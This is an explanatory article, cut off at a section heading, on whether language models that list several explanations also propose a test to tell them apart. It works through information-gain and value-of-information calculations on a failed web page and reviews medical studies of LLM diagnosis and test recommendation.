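# Do language models that list competing hypotheses propose the test that separates them?

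## What is a discriminating next step?

A discriminating next step is a question, test or observation whose likely result depends on which of several possible explanations is true. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often give several possible explanations at once for a fault, an illness or a puzzling result. A discriminating next step helps the person who asked find out which one is right.

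Suppose someone tells a chatbot only that a web page won't load. There are at least four plausible causes. The Wi-Fi may have failed, the site may be down, a browser extension (an add-on program) may be blocking the page, or the Domain Name System (DNS) may be faulty. DNS looks up the numeric address that a computer needs to reach a site by name.

A good reply lists the four causes and asks whether any other website loads in the same browser, which the user can check in about ten seconds. This is better than only listing the causes, or listing them and adding "tell me more about the problem". If other sites load, the Wi-Fi must be working, and the likely causes are the site itself and the extension. If nothing loads, trouble at a single site can't explain it, and the user should look at the Wi-Fi and the DNS.

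Inviting the user to say more can help, since they might mention that everything else loads fine. But they might just as easily describe the laptop, because they don't know which details matter.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, begins its support guide for this problem with the same check. The user tries another site in a new tab. If that fails too, the user tries the original page in a second browser. Each result leads to a different set of remedies.

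Checking whether other sites load doesn't fully separate the hypotheses. According to Mozilla's *Firefox and other browsers can't load websites*, an overloaded DNS server can make some or all sites unreachable, so a DNS fault remains possible even when other sites load. An extension might also block every page. The check still changes the odds considerably, because other sites will load if only one site is down but not if the Wi-Fi connection is dead.

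### The terms, and three ways to waste a question

A hypothesis is an explanation or answer that could still be true. A differential diagnosis, or differential, is a doctor's list of competing hypotheses for the same facts, usually ranked by likelihood. The word applies equally well to web pages. A next step is a question, test, observation or experiment that someone proposes in order to learn more.

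In troubleshooting, a next step is often an attempted repair as well. Mozilla's *Firefox can't load websites but other browsers can* advises users to disable their extensions one by one and reload the page each time. That is a discriminating step, since the page should come back if the extension was to blame and stay blank otherwise. But it checks one cause at a time, and if extensions are rarely to blame, the user will mostly learn that it was something else. Asking about other sites usually gets further for less effort. (How much further is something one can calculate.)

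Many sensible-sounding questions don't discriminate between hypotheses. Some are redundant, meaning that their answers already follow from what is known. If the user has said that other sites load, for example, asking whether the internet connection works adds nothing. A model makes this mistake when it fails to account for what an earlier answer implied, even if it never repeats a question word for word.

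A question is uninformative if its answer is about equally likely under every remaining hypothesis, even if no one has asked it before. "What were you hoping to read on the page?" is an obvious case, but questions about relevant facts can also be uninformative. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a handbook for intelligence analysts, gives the example of a high temperature, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence about which illness the patient has, because many illnesses cause it. In Heuer's terms, the temperature lacks diagnosticity.

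Steps that merely confirm the favoured hypothesis are the hardest to spot. Suppose a user reports that no site loads, and the main possible causes are the Wi-Fi and the DNS. The model favours the Wi-Fi and asks whether pages also fail on a phone using the same Wi-Fi. They do, and the model takes this as support. But pages would also fail on the phone if the household's DNS server had broken down, so the question doesn't help separate the two hypotheses. The model's mistake was to work out what a Wi-Fi fault would predict without checking what a DNS fault would predict.

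A better test, from Mozilla, is to type in the numeric address of a well-known site such as Google. If the site opens that way but not by name, DNS is probably at fault, whereas a dead Wi-Fi connection would block both.

In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer writes that analysts usually pick the most likely answer by intuition, find that the evidence supports it, and look no further. He points out that most of that evidence also fits other answers. No amount of it can prove the answer they picked, but a single item that contradicts a hypothesis may be enough to reject it.

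Whether a step discriminates therefore depends on which hypotheses remain. Trying a phone on the same Wi-Fi does little to separate a Wi-Fi problem from a DNS problem, but it would be a good test for separating a Wi-Fi problem from one caused by an extension on the laptop.

### What a bare list leaves to the reader

A model that lists enough causes will usually include the true one. This may hardly help the user, who still has to pick one and is the person least equipped to do so. A discriminating question gives the user a way to find out which cause is the true one.

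There is some evidence of how badly the picking can go. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a trial that gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide where to seek care. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now old models. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

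When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who discussed the scenarios with the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

Part of the loss happened after the models made their suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. If participants had been able to tell the good suggestions from the bad, that share should have risen much more. Bean and colleagues conclude that participants may not be able to identify the models' best suggestions.

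The trial did not compare a bare list with a list plus a well-chosen question, so it can't show that the question would have helped anyone. It does suggest that there was useful information left to ask for. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned further symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked.

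### Chamberlin and Platt

The American geologist T. C. Chamberlin gave a version of this advice in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, an 1889 lecture that *Science* printed the following year and again in 1965. He was mainly worried that investigators grow fond of their own explanations, as parents do of a child, and begin to notice the facts that suit them and neglect the ones that don't. Calling an explanation a "working hypothesis" was only a partial defence, in his view, because it could easily harden into what he called a ruling theory. He urged investigators to develop every tenable hypothesis side by side, so that they wouldn't become too attached to any one of them.

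The method also helps with choosing tests. Chamberlin wrote that each hypothesis suggests its own criteria and means of proof, and that the conflicts between hypotheses "whet the discriminative edge of each". In the web page example, someone thinking only about the Wi-Fi has no particular reason to try a second site. The idea comes from considering both the Wi-Fi and the site as possible causes and noticing that the test would turn out differently for each.

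Chamberlin also cautioned that several hypotheses may be true together. He thought that the basins of the Great Lakes had begun as river valleys, that ice had then dug them deeper, and that the earth's crust had bent downward beneath them. A geologist who established only one of these would have found a real cause but explained only part of how the basins formed. A computer can have two faults as well, and a dead Wi-Fi connection will hide a troublesome extension until someone fixes the Wi-Fi. He warned too that in practical affairs a quick decision with some error in it can be better than a precise one that comes late, so it is possible to ask too many questions before acting.

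Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, took up Chamberlin's method and gave the test a much larger part. Platt was a biophysicist at the University of Chicago who wanted to know why some sciences advanced so much faster than others. He put it down to a routine that researchers in molecular biology and high-energy physics applied to every problem:

1. Devise alternative hypotheses.
2. Devise a crucial experiment whose possible outcomes will each, as nearly as possible, exclude one or more of them.
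3. Carry out the experiment so as to get a clean result.
4. Start again with the possibilities that remain.

Platt compared this to climbing a tree, where the result at each fork determines which branch to take. Chemistry students follow such a tree when they identify an unknown sample. They add one reagent, then choose the next based on whether a red precipitate forms. Platt traced the idea to Francis Bacon, who called the experiments at the forks "Instances of the Fingerpost", after the signposts at forks in a road.

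Platt's example of benzene shows how clearly such a test can separate two hypotheses. Chemists wanted to know whether the bonds in the benzene ring alternate or are all equivalent. If they alternate, there should be five different compounds in which other groups replace two of the ring's hydrogen atoms. If the bonds are equivalent, there should be three. Chemists found three. Because the hypotheses predicted different numbers of compounds, chemists could decide between them by counting, without fine measurement.

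He also proposed that people who hear about an experiment ask, "But sir, what hypothesis does your experiment disprove?" This check also works well on a chatbot's replies. Asking whether other sites load passes because each answer would count against a particular hypothesis, while "tell me more" fails because it doesn't specify what any answer would count against.

Platt's larger claim, that this routine explains why some sciences advance much faster than others, has weaker support because he argued from success stories he had picked himself. *Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?* (Davis, 2006) describes the article's influence in fields from ecology to psychology. It also describes the severe criticism the article drew for its history and philosophy and for idealising the sciences Platt favoured. These objections don't undermine the narrower point that a test is useful when rival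 hypotheses predict different results.

Platt's standard of exclusion is too strict for everyday problems. If other sites load, a DNS fault is much less likely but still possible. Heuer's version suits such cases better. He suggests that analysts can estimate how probable a piece of evidence would be under each hypothesis. The more those probabilities differ, the better the step discriminates.

### Four separate abilities

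A model has to do four things to diagnose "the page won't load" by asking a good question, and it could be good at some and bad at others.

The list of hypotheses has to include the true cause. Besides the four causes above, Mozilla's guides mention security software, a wrongly set clock and, for trouble with a single website, a bad cookie or a damaged file in the browser's cache. If the true cause is missing, a question that neatly divides the list may only lead the user to the wrong item faster. Heuer cites psychological research which found that people, too, are rather poor at thinking of all the possibilities.

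The model then has to predict what each hypothesis implies. Heuer tells analysts to ask of every hypothesis what they should expect to see, and not to see, if it were true. These predictions require knowledge of the subject. A model might name DNS as a possible cause but wrongly assume that a DNS fault always takes down every site. It would then rule out DNS too quickly when the user reports that one other site loads.

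Choosing the step also requires comparing predictions across hypotheses. Heuer has analysts make a table with the hypotheses along the top and the evidence down the side, and read it one row at a time. Evidence with the same entry in every column has no diagnostic value, however well it fits the favoured hypothesis. He thinks people are most likely to overlook or misunderstand this part of the procedure, because the natural approach is to take one hypothesis and see how much evidence supports it. A model could have all the information needed to fill in the table without making this comparison.

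Finally, the model has to use the result. It fails to do this if it asks whether other sites load, the user says they do, and it still tells the user to restart the router.

A test that scores only the final diagnosis doesn't separate a model's ability to ask useful questions from its ability to use the answers. A model can guess the right cause after asking useless questions. It can also ask excellent questions but miss the cause because it fails to use the answers, in which case it gets the same score as a model that missed the cause without asking anything.

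## How is the worth of a question or test calculated?

We can work through the failed web page by hand, using made-up probabilities for the cause: 0.4 for the Wi-Fi, 0.3 for the site, 0.2 for a browser extension and 0.1 for DNS. To keep the sums short, suppose that exactly one of the four is at fault, that a DNS fault stops every site from loading, and that the extension blocks only this page.

Comparing questions requires a measure of how uncertain someone with these beliefs is. The usual one is entropy, which comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. To find it, multiply each probability by its own logarithm to base 2, add up the results and reverse the sign:

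H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, four equally likely causes have 2 bits, and a cause that is certain has 0. For the web page, the four terms are 0.529, 0.521, 0.464 and 0.332, which add up to about 1.85 bits. The total is a little less than 2 because some of the causes are likelier than others.

### Expected information gain

A good question should lower the entropy, or uncertainty, over the hypotheses. *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) uses Shannon's work to compare experiments by how much they reduce entropy, for cases where the aim is to learn about the world rather than to reach a decision.

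Nobody knows the answer before asking, so the calculation has to cover every answer that might come. One works out what one would believe after each answer, finds the entropy of those beliefs, and averages the results, giving more weight to likelier answers. The expected information gain (EIG) is the entropy now minus that average:

EIG = H(cause) − average H(cause | answer)

The vertical bar means "once one knows". Choosing each next step by such a calculation, from current beliefs, is known as Bayesian experimental design.

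The question "Do other sites load?" has two equally likely answers. If they do, the Wi-Fi and DNS are ruled out, the site's probability rises to 0.6 and the extension's to 0.4, and 0.97 bits of entropy remain. If they don't, the Wi-Fi's probability rises to 0.8 and DNS's to 0.2, and 0.72 bits remain. On average, 0.85 bits remain, so the EIG is 1.85 − 0.85, or 1 bit.

The realised information gain will differ a little from this, at 0.88 bits if other sites load and 1.12 if they don't. It can also be negative. Someone who is 90% sure that the Wi-Fi has failed, and then finds that it works, may have three plausible explanations where they had only one. Their entropy goes up, although they know more. The EIG, which is the average over all the possible answers, is never negative.

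Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, a review of the field, give a second way to write the EIG, with the cause and the answer trading places:

EIG = H(answer) − average H(answer | cause)

This method takes how hard the answer is to predict now and subtracts how hard it would be to predict if the cause were known. The result is the same number because the total uncertainty about the cause and the answer together can be added up in two ways. One is the uncertainty about the cause plus the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the cause is known. The other is the uncertainty about the answer plus the uncertainty about the cause that remains once the answer is known. For "Do other sites load?", the first sum is 1.85 + 0 and the second is 1 + 0.85. Since the totals must match, learning the answer removes as much uncertainty about the cause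 (1.85 − 0.85 = 1) as learning the cause would remove about the answer (1 − 0 = 1).

Working from the answer usually takes less effort, because a yes/no question has only two answers no matter how many causes there are. The table shows five questions about the web page.

| Question | When the answer is "no" | Probability of "no" | EIG in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do other sites load? | Wi-Fi or DNS fault | 0.5 | 1.00 |
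| Does the laptop reach the router? | Wi-Fi fault | 0.4 | 0.97 |
| Does the page load on a phone over mobile data? | Site down | 0.3 | 0.88 |
| Is the page failing to load? | Never | 0 | 0 |
| Is the minute on your clock an even number? | Half the time, whatever the cause | 0.5 | 0 |

In the top three rows, the cause determines the answer, so there is nothing to subtract and the EIG is the entropy of the answer. This entropy is highest when "yes" and "no" are equally likely, at 1 bit, which is the maximum EIG for any yes/no question.

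The bottom two rows both have an EIG of zero. The question about the page is redundant, and the one about the clock is uninformative. The answer about the clock is as unpredictable as a coin toss whether or not one knows the cause, so its EIG is 1 − 1 = 0.

The question with the least predictable answer is therefore not always the best one to ask. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Twenty Questions, in which a player has to identify a hidden person by asking questions. The player already knows that the person is a man born in the 20th century. The answers to "Is this person European?" and "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" are both hard to predict, with 0.97 and 0.89 bits of uncertainty in the paper's illustrative figures. For most candidates, though, the player knows whether they are European but not which kind of metal they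 prefer. After the subtraction, the question about Europe has an EIG of 0.80 bits and the question about metal has an EIG of 0.01 bits.

### Allowing for wrong answers

People misread screens and misunderstand questions, and a test can give a false result. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2026), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, include such errors in a version of the board game Battleship. One player asks yes/no questions about where the ships are, and a partner who can see them answers. If p is the probability that the true answer is "yes", and the partner gives the wrong answer with probability ε, then

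EIG = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

where H now stands for the entropy of a single yes/no matter with the probability in the brackets. The formula is the same subtraction as before. It takes the unpredictability of the answer one will hear and removes the part that comes from mistakes.

At an error rate of 10%, the best possible yes/no question has an EIG of 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, compared with 1 bit if every answer is correct. At an error rate of 20%, the maximum is 0.28 bits. The human players in the Battleship study answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, which would put the maximum at about 0.62 bits.

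Errors also change what one should believe after the test. If the user reports that other sites load, and one such report in ten is wrong, the probabilities are 0.54 for the site, 0.36 for the extension, 0.08 for the Wi-Fi and 0.02 for DNS. A model that rules out the Wi-Fi at this point is overconfident.

An easy question can therefore be worth more than a cleverer one. If users answer the router question wrong 10% of the time, its EIG drops from 0.97 to 0.51 bits. The phone question still has an EIG of 0.88 bits if they answer it reliably.

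Repeating a question is therefore also reasonable sometimes. With the same 10% error rate, asking again whether other sites load has an EIG of about 0.21 bits, because the first answer might have been a mistake. Repeating it only helps if the mistakes are independent. A user who thinks "other sites" means other pages on the same site will give the same wrong answer twice, so asking again is redundant.

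### Why more bits can be worth less

The user mainly wants the page to load and may not care which fault was stopping it. Suppose restarting the router fixes both a Wi-Fi fault and a DNS fault. If the site is down, the right action is to wait, and if the extension is to blame, the right action is to switch it off. Someone who asks nothing should restart the router, which is the right first action with probability 0.5.

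Asking whether the laptop reaches the router improves on this. If it doesn't (probability 0.4), the Wi-Fi has failed and restarting is certainly right. If it does, the site is the most likely cause, and waiting is right half the time. The overall chance of a right first action is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.7.

The phone question does better. If the page fails on mobile data (probability 0.3), the site is down and waiting is right. If it loads (probability 0.7), restarting the router is right in five cases out of seven. The total probability of choosing the right action is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8.

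So the router question raises the chance of a right first action by 0.2 and the phone question by 0.3, even though the router question has the higher EIG. Some of the information from the router question is about whether the fault lies in the Wi-Fi or in DNS, which makes no difference to what the user should do.

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, gave the general definition in a 1966 paper called *Information Value Theory*, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). The value of information is the result one can expect from acting after hearing the answer, minus the result one can expect from acting now:

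Value of information = average over answers of (best expected result given the answer) − best expected result now

"Best" means the person picks the most promising action each time. The result can be money, time, health or anything else they can quantify. Sheridan (1995), in *Reflections on information and information value*, draws the same contrast between Shannon's quantity, which is a fall in uncertainty, and Howard's, which is a difference in what one can gain by acting.

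Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. Its own cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If the company learns nothing more, its best bid is 5/4, which brings an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its exact cost before bidding would add 1/96 to that expected profit, while learning the exact lowest rival bid instead would add 27/96.

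Learning the rival bid to any given precision provides just one bit more information than learning the cost to the same precision, because the bid's range is twice as wide. But it is worth 27 times as much money. A company that knows the rival bid can choose whether to win the contract, and can win it at the highest possible price. Knowing its own cost gives it much less control over the outcome.

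Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, notes that EIG is a special case of the value of information. The two are equal when the "action" is to state a probability for each cause and the payoff is the logarithm of the probability given to the true cause. According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, Lindley later fitted his 1956 measure into a general theory in which the experimenter may choose any payoff.

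Bits can also measure what a question reveals about something other than the cause. Rainforth and colleagues point out that the unknown quantity can be almost anything, including a future prediction. For the web page, it could be the right remedy. The phone question still gives 0.88 bits about the remedy, while the router question drops to 0.61, so the order of the two now matches their usefulness. The match isn't perfect, because "Do other sites load?" gives a full bit about the remedy but raises the chance of a right first action by 0.3, exactly as much as the phone question does.

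There are sensible ways other than entropy to score what someone has learned. If the score were the chance of naming the true cause, these three questions would tie, since each raises that chance from 0.4 to 0.7. Ginebra (2007) observes in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* that there is no universal agreement on what can count as a valid measure of an experiment's information.

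The case for EIG is strongest when nobody knows yet how the information will be used. If a restart fails and the user has to phone someone for help, the first thing that person wants to know may be whether the fault is in the Wi-Fi or DNS, even though finding out seems pointless while a restart might fix either one.

### Cost, risk and when to stop asking

Suppose each wrong first action wastes ten minutes. Raising the chance of a right one by 0.3 then saves three minutes on average, and raising it by 0.2 saves two. Asking whether other sites load takes about ten seconds, so it is well worth doing. Fetching a phone, turning off its Wi-Fi and typing in the address might take a minute, which leaves two of the three minutes saved.

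Knowing the cause for certain would raise the chance that the first action is right from 0.5 to 1, which would save five minutes. A test that takes longer than that is not worth running before the first repair attempt, however conclusive it is. Howard used the clairvoyant to set this kind of limit. The value of perfect knowledge, which nobody can actually buy, is the most that any real investigation could be worth. The company in his example should not pay accountants anything near 1/96 to study its costs.

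If the user then finds that no other site loads, only the Wi-Fi and DNS explanations are left, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Typing in a site's numeric address, the check that Mozilla suggests, would separate them completely, with an EIG of 0.72 bits. But the user should restart the router in either case, so the test has zero value and there is no reason to ask for it first.

If the other sites do load, the user should also run the phone test. The fault lies with the site with probability 0.6 and with the extension with probability 0.4, and the two have different remedies. The test would take one minute and save four, by raising the chance of trying the right remedy first from 0.6 to 1.

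A person should therefore stop when no remaining question is worth the time it takes, even if there is still plenty of entropy left. Often this is because no answer could change what they would do next. It can also be because an answer would change it too rarely, or with too little benefit, to justify the time.

Grand and colleagues use a similar rule for Battleship, where a player can either ask a question or fire a shot. They compare the chance of hitting a ship now with the chance after hearing the answer to the best question. Since a later hit is worth less than an immediate one, they multiply the later chance by a discount between 0 and 1, and the player asks only if the result is higher than the current chance. In the web page example, asking about other sites raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.8, so the player should ask only if the discount is above 0.625. The player chooses the question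 for its EIG about the whole board, but a shot concerns a single square, so a player could ask more informative questions without winning more games.

Unequal stakes can affect a test's worth more than the bits it yields or the minutes it takes. Suppose a slow laptop has a 2% chance of a failing disk. Losing the files would cost its owner £1,000, and a backup drive that would save them costs £30. Without a test, the owner is slightly better off not buying the drive, because going without it costs £20 on average. A reliable disk check would let them buy the drive only if they needed it, at an average cost of 60p. The check is therefore worth £19.40, although its EIG is only 0.14 bits. A question that evenly divided the harmless causes of slowness might have seven times the EIG and be worth far less.

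The test may also carry a risk, as an exploratory operation does, and the expected harm is then subtracted from the test's worth. In a 1967 follow-up paper, Howard wrote that few decision-makers would judge a venture by its average return alone, and that most would want to see the whole range of outcomes and their probabilities. Someone who dreads a large loss can score it as more than proportionally bad and still use the same definition of value.

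### One question at a time, or a plan

The calculation so far treats each question as if it were the last. *PASOA* (2024), a paper on designing experiments in sequence, calls this approach greedy or myopic. It is easy to carry out, since one only has to pick the question with the highest EIG, get the answer, update the probabilities and repeat.

The greedy approach works perfectly for the web page. The first question is whether other sites load, which has an EIG of 1 bit. If they do, the phone question identifies the cause, and if they don't, the router question does. This second step has an average EIG of 0.85 bits, so the two steps together remove all 1.85 bits of uncertainty. Rainforth and colleagues show that the EIGs of successive steps always add up like this, provided every relevant belief is updated after each answer.

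The greedy method can also fail badly. Suppose a helper on the phone wants to know whether a lamp's switch is upside down, so that "up" means off. The switch is equally likely to be upside down or the right way up, and either way it is equally likely to be in the up or down position. "Is the switch up?" has an EIG of zero, because a "yes" is equally likely for both kinds of switch. "Is the lamp on?" has an EIG of zero for the same reason. Yet the two answers together settle the question, providing 1 bit of information. A greedy helper would evaluate each question separately and conclude that neither was worth asking.

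Two pieces of information can likewise be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. In Howard's bidding example, knowing the company's own cost alone is worth 1/96 and knowing the rival bid alone is worth 27/96, but knowing both is worth 29/96. Once the company knows the rival bid, knowing its own cost becomes twice as valuable, because it can then avoid winning a contract that would lose money. The rule for stopping can therefore also fail, since every single question may cost more than it is worth even when a pair of them would be worth their combined cost.

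Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, identified a condition under which they could prove a limit on how far a simple greedy method falls short of the best possible plan. Roughly, the expected benefit of a step must never grow as more answers come in. *Optimal Sampling Gaps for Adaptive Submodular Maximization* (2021) lists generalised binary search among the problems that meet this condition. This method uses questions to rule out hypotheses, and its measure of progress is how much probability the ruled-out hypotheses had.

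The web page is a problem of that kind, because each cause fixes the answer to each useful question. The lamp isn't, because the answers depend on the position of the switch as well as on the hypothesis. Learning one answer raises the worth of the other question from zero to one bit, which violates the condition. The proof therefore doesn't justify greedy choice in general, even when the score is EIG.

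The alternative is to plan several steps ahead. A plan is a rule that gives the next question for every possible run of earlier answers. The best plan, judged by total EIG, can never do worse than the greedy method, because the greedy method is itself one of the possible plans. But the best plan is hard to find. Ten yes/no questions have about a thousand combinations of answers, and the order of the questions multiplies the possibilities further. Grand and colleagues note that such planning is PSPACE-hard in general, which means that computer scientists know no efficient method for it and doubt that one exists. Grand and colleagues look one step ahead instead, which they describe as simple and effective in practice.

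One way to approximate a good plan is deep adaptive design, which Rainforth and colleagues describe in a review. Researchers train a neural network on simulated experiments before the real ones begin. The network then takes the results so far and returns the next experiment almost at once. In published tests, such networks chose better experiments than the usual greedy methods. Rainforth and colleagues attribute this partly to planning ahead and partly to avoiding the errors that arise when a greedy method has to approximate the updated probabilities after every step, so the comparison doesn't show how much planning alone helps.

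Looking ahead may not be worthwhile in a conversation of two or three questions. It might be when an answer means little without some other piece of information, as in the lamp example.

### What the calculation takes for granted

An EIG is calculated from beliefs about what the possible causes are, how probable each cause is, and how likely each answer is under each cause. It is only accurate if all three are right or nearly right.

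The list of hypotheses matters most, because the calculation can't show that the true cause is missing from it. Suppose the real cause is an unlisted one, a bad cookie, which is a small file that the site has stored in the browser. Other sites load, which leaves the site and the extension. The page also loads on the phone, which leaves only the extension. After these two excellent questions, the calculated entropy has fallen from 1.85 bits to zero, even though the extension isn't the cause.

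The error shows up when the user switches off the extension and the page still won't load. At that point the evidence contradicts every cause on the list. Murphy's system, a program for discovering scientific models from few experiments, routinely checks for this. When its best current model predicts new data badly, it prompts a language model for more candidates. One could instead include "something else" in the list from the start. That helps avoid giving the listed causes too much probability, but it's hard to say what "something else" predicts about a given test, and calculating an EIG requires a prediction.

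If the hypotheses are all wrong, choosing tests by EIG can also lead an experimenter to miss the evidence that would show this. Rainforth and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line to data. If the experimenter assumes the relation is straight, EIG is always highest at the two ends of the range, so someone testing a drug would try only the smallest and largest doses. If the relation is really a curve, they will never take the measurements in the middle that would reveal it.

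Changing the probabilities has a less dramatic effect. If the Wi-Fi had probability 0.7 and the other three causes 0.1 each, the router question would have an EIG of 0.88 bits and the question about other sites only 0.72, so the best question would change. Overconfidence does more damage, because with 0.97 for the Wi-Fi and 0.01 for each of the others, no question about the cause has an EIG above 0.25 bits, and a model using those probabilities would have little reason to ask anything. This is a practical concern because Choudhury and colleagues found that the probabilities they drew directly from language models often put far too much weight on a few hypotheses.

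The likelihoods, meaning the probability of each answer under each cause, are the easiest to overlook, but changing one for even the least likely cause can change how the questions rank. The example assumed that a DNS fault stops every site from loading, but according to Mozilla's guide it may stop only some. If other sites load in half of all DNS faults, the question about them is worth 0.89 bits instead of 1, which is less than the router question's 0.97. It also raises the chance of a right first action by 0.25 instead of 0.3, so the phone question is the most useful of the three by that measure.

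The two ways of writing EIG agree only if the probabilities behind them are consistent with one another, and Choudhury and colleagues point out that a language model's generally aren't. Asking the model for a cause and then for the answer that cause would produce implies different probabilities from asking it for an answer and then for the cause. The same question can therefore have two different EIGs, depending on whether the model is asked for the cause or the answer first.

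## When a model lists alternatives in one reply, does it also say how to tell them apart?

A model may be able to name a good test when asked and still not offer one to a user who only describes a problem. A user who writes "My page won't load" needs a test just as much as one who adds "How can I find out why?", but hasn't asked for it.

Nearly all the published evidence comes from prompts that ask for a test, and nearly all of it is medical. It suggests that recent models usually propose sensible tests when asked. No study seems to have measured how often a model that lists several explanations unprompted also proposes a step that would tell them apart.

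Even the evidence on requested tests is indirect. Researchers usually check whether a doctor considers a test useful or whether the patient's own doctors ordered it, and rarely whether it separates the hypotheses the model just listed.

### Tests on request

The case records of the *New England Journal of Medicine* describe real patients whose illnesses were hard to diagnose, and they usually lead up to the test that settled the diagnosis. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (*Science*, 2026), Brodeur and colleagues had o1-preview choose the next test in such cases. o1-preview, which OpenAI released in 2024, was an early "reasoning" model, meaning that it worked through a problem at length before answering. Two doctors compared its choices with what had happened to the patients and judged that it picked the right test in 87.5% of cases and a helpful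 one in another 11%.

That is a strong result for a model now two years old. It is also better evidence than most that a model can pick a test that separates hypotheses, because the reference test in these cases was often the one that decided between the remaining possibilities. But the result covers only one test per case, and an editor had already shaped each case around a single test.

*RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models only what a doctor would know at a first visit, which was the patient's basic details, medical history and physical examination. From this information, each model had to name the five most likely diagnoses and the five tests most needed to establish the diagnosis. Each test came with a short reason and a score for how necessary it was.

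GPT-5 was the best of the eleven models at naming the disease. Its first choice was right in 57.1% of 8,567 cases, and its list of five included the true disease in 72.3%. In the other 27.7%, all five diagnoses were wrong, so even a test that perfectly separated them would only have helped a doctor choose among wrong answers.

The models then received the results of the tests the patients had undergone, and GPT-5's first choice was right in 81.0% of cases, a rise of 24 points. This shows how much test results can help, but the patients' own doctors had chosen the tests, so it doesn't show how well GPT-5 would have done with the tests it recommended.

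The main text gives accuracy figures for the diagnoses but not for the tests. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, rated each test's clinical usefulness from one to five, and a test counted as useful if it scored above three. Even perfect ratings would not show whether the tests separated the five diagnoses, because GPT-5 nano rated how useful each test was for the patient rather than how much its result would differ depending on the diagnosis.

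The prompt asked for tests to establish "the diagnosis", which may also have encouraged the models to confirm a favourite. The RareLens system, which merges the models' answers into one ranking, goes further by taking its recommended tests from whichever leading diagnosis has the broadest support among the models. Such a test may still separate the diagnoses very well, as when a genetic test confirms one rare disease and so makes the others unlikely. But the procedure never compares the result expected under the leading diagnosis with the results expected under the second or third.

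Results look far worse under a stricter score. In *Beyond English Benchmarks*, Souza, Melo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in Portuguese and English from 2,892 case reports in Brazilian medical journals, and tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, MedGemma-27B and Sabiá-4 on it. One prompt asked for a differential diagnosis. Another told the model to act as the doctor ordering the tests and to make specific requests, such as an abdominal CT scan with contrast rather than just "imaging". A program then compared each list with the corresponding list from the case report.

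The score, called F1, runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of the model's items that are on the reference list with the share of the reference list that the model named. The best scores for differentials were between 0.20 and 0.27, but every model scored below 0.10 for tests in both languages. A model would score 0.10 if it named ten tests and only one of them was among the ten in the case report.

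These figures may reflect the matching more than the models' ability. A case report lists the tests that its doctors happened to order, and Souza and colleagues note that recommending tests rarely has a single correct answer. In their methods section, they explain how the program matched disease names, using an index limited to disease terms, but not how it matched test names. They also used separate prompts for the differential and the tests, so they didn't ask the model for tests that would separate the diagnoses on its own list.

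### A marking scheme that mentions discriminating checks

Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, come closer to the question. They had eight models write second opinions on 190 of the *New England Journal* cases. Each model played up to five specialists, who wrote separate opinions and then reviewed a joint report until they agreed on it or ran out of rounds. One marking criterion, the quality of the differential, covered the relevance and order of the hypotheses, the evidence for and against them, and "concrete discriminating checks".

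GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with openly available weights, gave marks from 0 to 3, using instructions the researchers had tuned against the ratings of six doctors. It gave 80.9% of the 3,040 final reports the top mark for their differential diagnosis. GPT-5.6-Sol, the strongest of the eight models, received the top mark in all 190 cases for the reasoning its lead specialist wrote before any discussion.

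This is the best available evidence that a recent model can list alternatives and propose checks between them in the same reply. It would be stronger if the judge had scored the checks separately. A single score covers the hypotheses, the evidence and the checks, so the judge may have given a 3 to a well-argued differential with only a token check at the end.

In cases held back to test it, the judge's scores for this criterion also differed from the doctors' by about 0.56 of a point on average, which matters when most reports score at or near the top mark. The models were also given each case's title and identifier, and because the cases are public, some models may have reproduced memorized answers.

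Bokov and colleagues also varied how much the prompt required. In the structured version, the model had to give a differential with reasoning and a section on diagnostic and treatment tactics. In the free-form version, it had to give a self-contained clinical opinion and state missing information and assumptions. Free-form final reports scored slightly higher than structured ones for the differential (2.81 compared with 2.77) but lower for management (2.44 compared with 2.74). Reports earn a higher management score for specific, prioritised actions, including diagnostic ones.

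So the models didn't need a form to fill in to produce a differential that the judge rated well. (The averages leave out 40 of the 1,520 free-form reports and two of the structured ones, because the judge was unable to mark their differentials.) Explicitly requesting a plan did produce better plans, which suggests that models leave out some useful next steps when they aren't prompted for them. This evidence is weak, because the structured prompt also gave more detailed guidance on clinical reasoning. A request for a specialist's second opinion is also a strong cue to discuss tests, and an ordinary user's message may not contain such a cue.

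### Useful tests that don't separate the list

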